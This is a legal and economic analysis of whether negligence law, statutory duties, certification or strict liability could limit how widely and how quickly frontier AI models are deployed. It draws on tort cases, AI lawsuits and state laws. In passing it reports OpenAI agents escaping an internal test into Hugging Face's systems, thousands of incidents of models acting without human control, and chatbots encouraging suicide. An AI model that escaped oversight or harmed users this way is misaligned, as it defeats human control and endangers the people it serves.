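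In *Miller v. Jackson* (1977), the English Court of Appeal found such a risk too great. Cricket balls from a village ground kept landing in the gardens of new houses next door, and two of the three judges held the club negligent. A different majority refused to order the club to stop playing. The club could therefore carry on and pay for the damage, which left it in much the same position as an injurer under strict liability.

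The remaining authorities are the Restatements, summaries of American case law that the American Law Institute publishes and many courts follow. Ramakrishnan relies on a comment to section 292 of the Second Restatement (1965), under which a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the social utility of the defendant's conduct or of the manner in which the defendant carried it out. He emphasises the "or" because it lets a court condemn the conduct itself as well as how it was done. Under the same section, courts consider whether a less dangerous course would serve the same purpose. A developer with a risky new model could, most obviously, keep offering the old one.

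Even a court that applied section 292 to a whole deployment would not produce the right scale. In the earlier variation with residual harm of 60 per unit, the best scale was three units. At nine units, the developer gains 405 after paying for care and causes expected harm of 540, so the court would find the deployment unreasonable. The developer could avoid liability by cutting to six units, where the gain and the harm are both 360, and would have no reason to go lower. If residual harm were 20 per unit, the court would find nine units reasonable, since the gain is more than twice the harm.

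The Third Restatement (2010) points the other way. Comment f to section 7 covers claims that merely manufacturing a product is negligent. It allows the judge to consider competing social concerns and the groups affected when deciding whether the manufacturer owed any duty of care. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that a no-duty ruling is a blanket judgment that a whole category of claims lies outside negligence law. After such a ruling, the jury never considers whether the defendant was careful.

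Ramakrishnan doubts that many judges would make such a ruling if a chatbot had encouraged a child to kill himself. But he suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, sometimes by finding no duty, so that liability does not suppress models with wide public benefits. A claim that a useful model reached too many people would be an obvious candidate for dismissal on that ground.

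### Cigarettes, alcohol and handguns

American courts have rejected most arguments that a whole kind of product does more harm than good. A comment in the Second Restatement treats ordinary whiskey and tobacco as acceptable products even though whiskey makes people drunk and smoking damages their health. In *Adamo v. Brown & Williamson* (2008), smokers argued that a tobacco company should have sold only light cigarettes. New York's highest court ruled against them because they had not shown that smokers would accept the substitute. The court reasoned that making every sale of a regular cigarette a ground for liability would amount to banning the product, which was a job for legislators.

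Maryland's highest court came closer to condemning a category of product in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985). It refused to hold the makers of ordinary handguns strictly liable for shootings, but made an exception for the cheap, easily hidden pistols known as Saturday night specials, which it thought had little use except in crime. The state legislature abolished the exception three years later. In 2005, Congress went further and protected gun manufacturers and dealers from most suits over crimes committed with their products. Weil attributes this law mainly to the politics of gun control.

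The closest precedent for a claim about scale is *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Relatives of people killed with handguns argued that manufacturers had oversupplied states with weak gun laws, and that traffickers took the surplus to New York. A federal jury found several of the companies negligent. A federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether the manufacturers owed the victims a duty of care under state law, and it said they did not. The judges worried about liability to an almost unlimited number of people, and noted that the families had not shown how much the oversupply added to the danger from all the guns in society. Both sides of the dispute over AI can cite the case, because the jurors found fault with how much the companies sold and where, but judges overruled them.

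In November 2026, a California appeals court agreed that four school districts could not pursue negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The companies' products have very large numbers of users.

AI differs from these products in ways that could help a plaintiff. Smokers and drinkers mostly know the dangers, and what they enjoy is hard to separate from what harms them. Weil similarly argues that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. A court could also condemn one model without banning AI. But a plaintiff who argues that better safeguards were possible is alleging a lack of care, and a developer that installed them could go on deploying as widely as before.

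### Waiting longer, never releasing or serving fewer people

People who say a developer was wrong to deploy a model may mean that it should have waited, should never have released that model, or should have served fewer people. Courts are likely to treat these complaints very differently.

A claim that the developer should have waited has the best chance of reaching a jury, and several plaintiffs have already made one. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the family of a teenager who died by suicide blame a chatbot that allegedly encouraged him. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into a week, and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to probe the model for dangerous behaviour. Ramakrishnan lists six later suits with similar allegations. In one, the plaintiff also alleges that Microsoft approved the release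 through a joint safety board even though it knew OpenAI had cut the testing short.

In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI said GPT-4o had passed tests concerning users' mental health, and it also cited guardrails and later updates. Both sides are therefore arguing about precautions. A judge could send that argument to a jury without anyone having to decide how many people should use a chatbot.

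*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Of the eight that the plaintiffs' lawyers described in their request to the court, five concern deaths, and in four the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a statute (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The litigation was still growing in October, when Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted four new private suits expected to join it in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

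Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next with too little testing, and Iowa has brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These suits challenge the pace of development, but again by alleging that OpenAI did too little before each release.

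In an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She claimed negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), she blamed the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2025, but judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling established only that such a claim could proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

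These suits don't show that negligence law can already limit the scale of AI, even though plaintiffs are suing over releases and judges are letting the cases continue. Very little of the claims in *Garcia* and *Raine* would remain without the allegations about skipped tests, missing safeguards and dangerous design features.

A claim that the developer should never have released the model could reach a jury if it concerned one model with a serious fault the developer knew about. *Lance* supports such a claim, and the plaintiff could point to an older model that would have served most users nearly as well. Reaching the jury would be easier still if courts accepted Ramakrishnan's proposal, under which the plaintiff would need no further evidence of carelessness when a model behaves in ways closely analogous to a serious crime or deliberate wrong.

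The claim becomes much weaker if it covers every model above some level of capability. It then resembles the cases about cigarettes and handguns, and a judge would probably dismiss it. Even when the claim is narrow, a developer may dispute whether it owed a duty to people with whom it had no relationship. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

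People also cannot use negligence law to block a dangerous release before it happens. Choi compares risky conduct that has not yet hurt anyone to running a red light without hitting another car. The driver may get a ticket but is not liable in negligence. People who want a court to intervene sooner have to use another kind of law. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition statute. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) cites the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and later reports of thousands of other incidents in which models acted without human control.

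The claim that a developer served too many people is the least likely to reach a jury. *Lance* and *Bolton* concern activities that should not have happened at all. The families in *Hamilton* did complain about quantity, but they lost. Even if a judge recognised a duty to serve fewer people, the plaintiff would still have to prove that the excess caused her injury.

### Tracing the harm to the careless part

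Negligent defendants pay only for harm that their carelessness caused, not for all the harm that their activity caused. The plaintiff must show that she would probably have escaped harm if the defendant had done the same thing carefully. In *Perkins v. Texas & New Orleans Railroad* (1962), a train hit a car at a crossing in Louisiana and killed a passenger. The train was travelling at 37 miles an hour, 12 above the railroad's own limit. The court ruled for the railroad because nobody had shown that keeping to 25 would have prevented the accident.

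This requirement is easiest to meet when the careless act is the release itself. The plaintiff then need only show that the model caused the harm and that she, or whoever used it to attack her, would not have got the same result from a different model. Choi argues that a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible even if the system's behaviour surprised everyone, provided that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

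A plaintiff who claims that a developer released a model too early has more to prove. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and Adam Raine died in April 2025, so a delay of a few months would not in itself have saved him. His family therefore need to show that fuller testing would have exposed the fault, that OpenAI would have fixed it, and that the fix would have protected him. As Choi notes, a developer can reply that extra safety measures would not have prevented the injury.

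Somebody hurt in the first weeks after a rushed launch could argue that a delay alone would have kept her safe, at least for a while. Courts may treat that as a coincidence. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a tram that was going too fast. At the proper speed the tram would have been somewhere else, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court did not accept that speeding had caused the accident, because speeding had not made a falling tree more likely to hit the tram. The comparison is imperfect, since an early launch lengthens the time people are exposed. But if the launch was careless because tests were missing, a court will probably require an injury that the tests could have prevented. Damages limited to such injuries would give the developer too little reason to wait, as in the earlier example of a month's delay.

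A plaintiff who claims that the developer served too many users will usually be unable to prove that the excess use caused her injury. Suppose a court decides that the developer in the base example should have stopped at seven units instead of nine, and that every unit is equally likely to cause harm. A person injured by one of the nine units usually cannot tell which it was. The chance that it was one of the two extra units is only 22%, and a civil plaintiff has to show that it was more likely than not. She therefore loses, as does everyone else the model injures, so the developer pays nothing for exceeding the limit and keeps deploying nine units.

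The table repeats the calculation for higher levels of residual harm, assuming that reasonable care still costs 10 per unit and is still worth taking.

| Residual harm per unit | Units deployed | Best number of units | Chance that an injury came from the excess | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 7 | 22% | 225 |
| 40 | 9 | 5 | 44% | 45 |
| 60 | 9 | 3 | 67% | −135 |

The chance that the excess caused a given injury passes 50% when residual harm reaches 45, also the point where the whole deployment begins to do more harm than good. These thresholds coincide because the value of each further unit falls linearly, and other assumptions would separate them somewhat. In this example, though, victims can prove that the excess caused their injuries only when they could already argue that the whole deployment was unreasonable. The claim about scale therefore fails in the milder cases,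 where it would be most useful.

A plaintiff can avoid this problem if the extra units went to people she can identify. Suppose the developer reached nine units by opening its service to children under sixteen. An injured fifteen-year-old can show that she would have been safe without that expansion. But her complaint is then about whom the developer served, and the developer can answer it by excluding children and looking for two more units' worth of adult customers.

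## Drafting a negligence standard that would limit scale

Under ordinary negligence law, courts would probably do little about the two extra units in the base example. But courts can define the duty of care more precisely than "act reasonably", and legislatures can create a new duty. The table compares five standards they might adopt.

| Standard | What it would forbid | Who sets the threshold | Evidence needed | What it binds |
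|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible precautions | Leaving out a safeguard that was available and practicable | Courts, with help from experts | A named safeguard, its cost and its effect | Testing and safeguards; release until that work is done |
| Stated residual risk | Releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeds a set figure | A legislature, regulator or court | A numerical estimate of the risk left after safeguards | Release; also breadth of use if the figure covers total harm |
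| Published framework or industry custom | Breaking one's own commitments or falling below common practice | Developers | The developer's documents and its rivals' practices | Whatever developers have promised: usually release, sometimes training |
| Statutory duty of care | Failing to take reasonable steps against the risks the statute covers | A legislature in outline, then officials and courts | Proof from the developer; government tests | Mainly design and release |
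| Certification in exchange for protection from suit | Falling below the certifier's standard, for developers that opt in | Private certifiers under government supervision | The certifier's inspections | Company-wide practices, including training and internal deployment, but not breadth of use |

### Requiring every feasible precaution

A court could require a developer to take every feasible precaution. If "feasible" means worth the cost, this standard is the same as the Hand formula, and the developer in the base example still deploys nine units. But the US Supreme Court has read the word more strictly. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust in mills, it held that "feasible" in a worker-safety statute meant "capable of being done", so the regulator did not have to show that the benefits justified the cost.

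The stricter reading can limit scale, though the developer would rather break the rule than comply. Suppose further safeguards would cost the developer 30 per unit and cut residual harm per unit from 20 to 5. They fail the Hand formula, but they are feasible. If the developer installs them, it deploys six units and earns 180. If it leaves them out, each victim can show a 75% chance that they would have saved her, so every victim wins. The developer then pays for all the harm, deploys seven units and earns 245, as under strict liability. It therefore breaks the rule, and welfare reaches its maximum of 245. If heavy fines forced the developer to comply, welfare would be 150, compared with 225 under ordinary negligence.

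Few judges would adopt a standard hoping that developers would break it, so the milder reading is more likely. Under that reading, developers could install every safeguard that experts can name and reduce injuries per million users, yet total injuries could keep rising because use grew faster than the injury rate fell. A regulator that tracked only the rate would conclude that the problem was shrinking.

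### Setting a limit on residual risk

A legislature could instead forbid developers to release a model if too much risk remains after safeguards. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable". The state later dropped the ban and replaced much of the text with provisions closer to California's.

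A numerical limit on harm controls scale only if it applies to the whole deployment rather than to each use of a model. In the base example, each unit has a residual harm of 20, so the model passes a limit of 25 per unit and the developer still deploys nine units. A limit of 140 on total expected harm stops the developer at seven.

To set such a ceiling correctly, a court must know what reasonable care costs, how much harm remains after it, and how quickly the value of further use falls as deployment grows. Suppose the court knows everything except the residual harm, which it estimates at e per unit. It will then set the ceiling where a further unit is worth 10 + e, at 9 − e/10 units. If the true residual harm is 20 and the developer obeys, the loss compared with the best outcome is

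(e − 20)²/20.

| Court's estimate of residual harm per unit | Units allowed | Social welfare | Loss against the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 9 | 225 | 20 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 233.75 | 11.25 |
| 20 | 7 | 245 | 0 |
| 40 | 5 | 225 | 20 |
| 60 | 3 | 165 | 80 |
| 90 or more | 0 | 0 | 245 |

The ceiling helps only if the court's estimate is above zero and below twice the true figure. If the estimate is too low, the ceiling is too loose but still better than none. If the estimate is more than twice the true figure, the ceiling is so tight that it does more damage than the excess deployment it was meant to prevent.

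The court has less room for error about the value of the model. Suppose it knows residual harm is 20 but believes the first unit is worth 80 instead of 100. It will allow five units, and the ceiling's whole benefit disappears. In this example, undervaluing the first unit by 20% causes as large a loss as overestimating the harm by 100%. A developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate the value, and the court would struggle to check its figures.

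As the previous section explained, a victim usually cannot prove that the excess units injured her, so a ceiling needs a rule that makes the developer pay for all the harm from an oversized deployment. Under that rule, the developer would ignore a ceiling of three units, because it would earn 225 by obeying but 245 by deploying seven units and paying for all the harm. Damages therefore protect society from the court's worst overestimates of harm, provided that the developer can pay and that courts measure actual injuries better than they predict future ones. A court order to stop at three units would not provide this protection.

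Published estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of two. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. This eightfold difference remained after months of argument between the two groups. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

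These figures cover every developer over long periods and concern one extreme outcome, so they are not estimates of r. A court could estimate more common harms, such as fraud, from records of past cases. But for catastrophes, it would have to choose between experts who disagree roughly as much as the tournament's participants did. If the true residual harm were 20 and the court's estimate were eight times too high, it would forbid the deployment and lose the full 245. If its estimate were eight times too low, it would allow 8.75 units and recover less than a quarter of what negligence loses.

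If the true residual harm is above 45, even a complete ban is better than nine units. Any ceiling is then an improvement, so overestimating the harm matters much less and the rule about twice the true figure no longer applies. People who agree about how often courts make mistakes can therefore reasonably disagree about a crude limit, supporting it if they think the harm is that high and fearing it if they think the harm is low.

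Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that developers use risk estimates to help set capability limits for models, and then rely mainly on those limits. It is easier to test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen than to estimate the chance that somebody will succeed. But a capability limit applies to the model itself, so a developer can release a model that meets the limit to any number of users.

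Some laws use scale as a trigger for further duties. As Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A developer above these thresholds has more obligations but is still allowed to grow.

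Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover many ordinary models. He also points out that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the initial training. Court rulings would become outdated even faster. If computing power for frontier training keeps growing fivefold a year, a judge who rules three years after a model's release will be considering a model trained with less than a hundredth of the computing power used for the newest ones.

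If a limit on residual risk were failing, assessors would give very different risk estimates for the same model, and developers would choose the assessors who gave the lowest ones. Published estimates would cluster just below the limit. Judges could also check afterwards whether models with similar estimates had caused similar amounts of harm.

### Holding developers to their own promises

A court could avoid choosing a number by enforcing one the developer has already chosen. Most frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will need before going further. Some frameworks include commitments about activity levels. In its first framework, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities.

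In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may therefore have legal force without a new statute. A company's own rules carry less weight. Courts usually let jurors see them but do not treat every breach as negligence, partly because that would penalise companies for setting high standards.

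Following the standard does not guarantee safety from a lawsuit either. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not having working radio receivers. Most tugs lacked them, but the court rejected the industry's custom because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Someone who objects to how fast every frontier developer is growing has no comparable device to name, and would have to persuade the court that an entire industry was doing too much.

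State legislatures have made published frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from internal deployment. Under the statute, a catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the act gives victims no new right to sue over a faulty framework.

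New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade outlet The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

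| Law | In effect | Main duties | Limit on training, release or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | None beyond the developer's own commitments |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | None beyond the developer's own commitments |
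| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | None beyond the developer's own commitments |

None of the three laws caps the size of a training run or the number of users. They would affect a negligence suit through the evidence they produce. If a developer promised to withhold a model until it had certain safeguards and then released it without them, a victim could use the published framework to show what the developer had failed to do. She could also argue that the developer broke the statute. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat breaking a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Audits could also help her by revealing breaches that outsiders would otherwise never discover.

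SB 53's computing power threshold may also miss some important models. It covers the computing power used in later stages of training as well as the first, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 still fell below it. A developer that has trained one model above the threshold still needs a framework, but some more specific duties, such as publishing a report before release, apply only to models above the threshold.

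The main weakness of this standard is that developers can rewrite their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, a developer can relax its requirements because a rival has been careless.

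The frameworks' revision history would show whether this was happening. One warning sign would be a developer replacing a firm commitment with a vague one shortly before releasing a model that the old wording would have held back. Another would be a change in what employees write down. Kierans and colleagues want developers to document and explain their trade-offs between risk and benefit. Such records could give a court the developer's own estimate of what wider deployment was worth and how much harm it might do. But lawyers would advise staff to stop recording estimates once plaintiffs started using the records in court.

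### Putting a duty of care into a statute

In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a federal duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. The talks involved Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

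Three days later, Rozen (2026) gave more detail in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

When the complaint is about scale, a duty that officials enforce has a large advantage over a lawsuit, because the government can act before anyone is hurt and does not have to prove that the eighth or ninth unit injured a particular person. A statute could therefore forbid excess deployment even where every victim would lose in court. The Senate proposal, as Rozen described it, did not do this. It set a duty for how companies design their products and included a power to block their release, but a developer that satisfied the government on both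 could serve as many people as it liked.

The clause about state laws could also weaken the existing limits if it covered court judgments as well as statutes such as SB 53. The federal duty might then replace state negligence law for the largest risks, and victims might have no claim unless Congress gave them one. If the clause covered only statutes, victims could still sue for negligence under state law.

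The negotiators did not finish the bill before the November elections. Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and nobody had published a text by mid-September. Donald Trump said that month that existing powers were adequate, so he might have vetoed a bill that passed Congress. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz told them that the committee could not take up a bill until the short session after the elections.

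Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, and by late November the debate had moved to what the next Congress should do (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). In a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, called for outside evaluation of AI models and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also asked Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human direction. A ban would directly limit an activity that developers carry on mostly out of public view.

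Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, replied with a plan to require independent evaluation and hold developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). Other Democrats had published proposals in October. Maria Cantwell's framework gives the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Making suits easier to win could increase what developers pay for careless harm, but they would not pay for residual harm unless Congress also changed the standard.

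A statutory duty can fail by becoming a routine exchange of documents. The developer sends its proof, officials lack the staff or knowledge to challenge it, and the government never blocks anything. One sign of this would be officials accepting every submission while their own auditors keep finding faults the developers had not reported. Another would be "reasonable steps" coming to mean whatever the largest developers already do.

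### When developers cannot predict the standard

If Congress passed a duty of care without defining "reasonable", developers would have to guess what courts would require. Some careful developers would probably lose lawsuits they should have won. An unpredictable standard unintentionally limits activity, because a developer that fears paying damages despite taking care has a reason to train and deploy less.

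Suppose courts wrongly hold the careful developer in the base example liable for a quarter of the residual harm. The developer then expects to pay 5 per unit in damages and 10 for care, so it stops at 8.5 units instead of 9. Welfare rises from 225 to 233.75, the same as under a ceiling set by a court that estimates residual harm at 5 per unit. If courts held the developer liable for all the residual harm, the rule would amount to strict liability.

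But a developer can often protect itself more cheaply by looking careful than by doing less. Suppose it could avoid the mistaken verdicts by spending 4 per unit on reports and legal reviews that prevent no harm. That is cheaper than paying 5 in damages, so it would buy them and deploy 8.6 units. Welfare would then fall to 197.8, compared with 225 under accurate courts. Deployment would fall by almost as much, but the developer would waste 34 on paperwork.

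Courts also make the opposite mistake of letting careless developers escape liability. If courts never held careful developers liable, the developer in the example would keep taking care unless careless developers avoided paying for more than 75% of the harm they caused. If careful developers mistakenly had to pay for a quarter of the harm they caused, that threshold would drop to 62.5%, because taking care would no longer fully protect them from liability. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that uncertainty can lead people to take too much or too little care, depending on how much extra care improves their chances in court.

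Mistaken liability is also unlikely to fall where residual harm is greatest. The family of a teenager who talked to a chatbot can identify the company and produce the conversation, but a hospital may never learn which model helped the people who attacked it. Developers would therefore have more reason to limit companionship and advice than tools that criminals use against strangers. If the restraint came from legal uncertainty instead of actual danger, developers would withdraw services that attract lawsuits while expanding others that independent testers consider more dangerous, and their spending on legal records would grow faster than their spending on safeguards.

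### Certification in exchange for protection from suit

Ball proposes a voluntary certification scheme to give developers more certainty. The government would authorise and supervise several private certifiers, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. If one of them certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, victims could not sue that developer in tort over its customers' misuse of its models. Developers that stayed out would remain under ordinary tort law.

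Ball would certify companies rather than individual models, so a certifier could examine a developer's research practices and the models it uses only internally, which outsiders now find very hard to assess. But almost all the measures he suggests are matters of care, such as checking training data for security weaknesses, protecting models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, monitoring for illicit requests and giving the government early access for testing. None would limit how many people use a model.

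Negligence already excuses a careful developer from paying for residual harm, so protection from suit is valuable mainly because it avoids legal costs and court errors. Suppose that all the harm in the base example comes from customers' misuse, and that courts wrongly charge careful developers for a quarter of it. Certification would then save the developer 5 per unit, so the developer would accept extra precautions costing up to that amount. If the certifier required no extra precautions, the developer would go back to nine units, and society would lose the limit on scale that court errors had accidentally created.

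The exchange is worthwhile only if the extra precautions prevent at least slightly more harm than they cost. Suppose they cost 4 per unit, so the certified developer deploys 8.6 units. If they prevent 10 of harm per unit, welfare rises from 233.75 to 283.8. If they prevent only 3, it falls to 223.6. But the Hand formula already requires any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs, if a court can verify it. Ball's scheme therefore works best if certifiers can check things that courts cannot, such as how a developer monitors its internal models every day.

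Van der Merwe and colleagues give reasons to be cautious about shielding developers from lawsuits when they comply with safety rules. Courts now usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, which gives companies a reason to address dangers the rules don't yet cover. Courts in many states may also be harder for an industry to influence than one regulator. Several competing certifiers might resist a single powerful lobby, but they would need developers' business, and a developer could look for the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. Kierans and colleagues instead suggest certification by a federal body, rewarded with a limit on liability, but they acknowledge that limiting what a company pays does not reduce the harm it might cause.

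If certification were failing, developers would switch certifiers after a refusal, or certifiers would rarely refuse. The clearest evidence would come from comparing how often criminals successfully misused models from certified and uncertified developers, after allowing for how capable and widely used the models were. Somebody would have to keep collecting that information once victims could no longer sue, because lawsuits are one of the main ways the public learns what a developer knew.

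## Replacing negligence with strict liability

Even under the best-drafted negligence standard, a court has to decide what a careful developer would have done. Under strict liability, the developer in the base example expects to pay 20 in damages on each unit, so it stops at seven, the best number for society, without a judge having to consider how many units there should be.

### Putting a price on scale

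Strict liability works like a price because the developer compares the expected damages from another unit with that unit's value, which it knows far better than any court does. A court that capped deployment could lose the whole benefit by undervaluing the first unit by 20%, but under strict liability it doesn't need to value the model. Mistakes about harm also do less damage. If awards are 25% too high or too low, the developer deploys half a unit too few or too many, and society loses 1.25. A victim also no longer has to show that one of the two excess units injured her, because the developer pays for harm from every unit.

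Strict liability affects pace as well as scale. Suppose that, in the earlier example of postponing a launch by a month for more testing, the repairs cut harm by 20% instead of 15%. A court that counted only the repairs would compare 33 in prevented harm with 34 in lost profit, and would not require the delay. A developer under strict liability would earn 251 over the year, after damages, if it waited and 245 if it did not, so it would wait. It would also gain from safety research that courts would not know to require.

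Under strict liability, lawyers would still argue about blame. Ramakrishnan expects that when it is unclear whether a model caused an injury, judges would be more lenient towards the victim if the developer seemed careless, whatever the official rule. He also notes that victims have less reason to investigate a company's safety practices if they can win without it. But he doubts that they would investigate much less, because punitive damages would still depend on how badly the defendant behaved.

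### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts could impose strict liability without new legislation by classifying frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Under section 20 of the Third Restatement, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The standard example is blasting, which Weil compares to frontier AI development, along with keeping a pet tiger.

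Foreseeability is the easiest part to prove, since developers publish lists of the dangerous abilities they test for. Physical harm is harder to prove because the Restatement defines it as bodily injury or damage to land or tangible property. An attack that shuts down a water system and makes people ill would count, but a theft of money or medical records generally would not.

A risk can be highly significant because harm is likely or because it would be severe. Catastrophic AI risks would have to qualify on severity, and a court would hear from experts who disagree widely about the probability of harm.

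The Restatement's wording about reasonable care fits the economic theory well, because it directs strict liability towards activities with a large residual harm, where ignoring activity levels does society the most harm. But the wording refers to reasonable care by "all actors", which causes a problem when the harm comes from misuse. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is not taking reasonable care, and the attack would not happen if he were. A comment in the Restatement treats guns the same way, attributing the danger to their improper use rather than their sale. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to people who use them.

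The doctrine therefore fits best when a model causes harm without any human wrongdoer and the developer is using the model itself. This was the case when OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's systems. Even then, Hugging Face lost control of data and credentials, which probably does not count as physical harm.

### The leaking tank car

In January 1979, the chemical company American Cyanamid shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, in a tank car that began to leak at a railway yard just south of Chicago. The authorities evacuated nearby homes, and the clean-up cost the railroad that owned the yard almost $1 million. The railroad argued that shipping such a chemical through a city was abnormally dangerous, so Cyanamid should pay even if it had been careful.

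In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable for a leak of acrylonitrile from a rail car and left the railroad to pursue its negligence claim. Judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in law and economics, accepted the theory of activity levels, explaining that strict liability gives people a reason to move, change or reduce an activity when more care would be futile. But he reasoned that acrylonitrile does not corrode steel, so the car leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect it properly, and negligence law could deal with that. He also did not think shippers could sensibly send such chemicals around every large city, because the railway network runs through those cities and detours would bring risks of their own.

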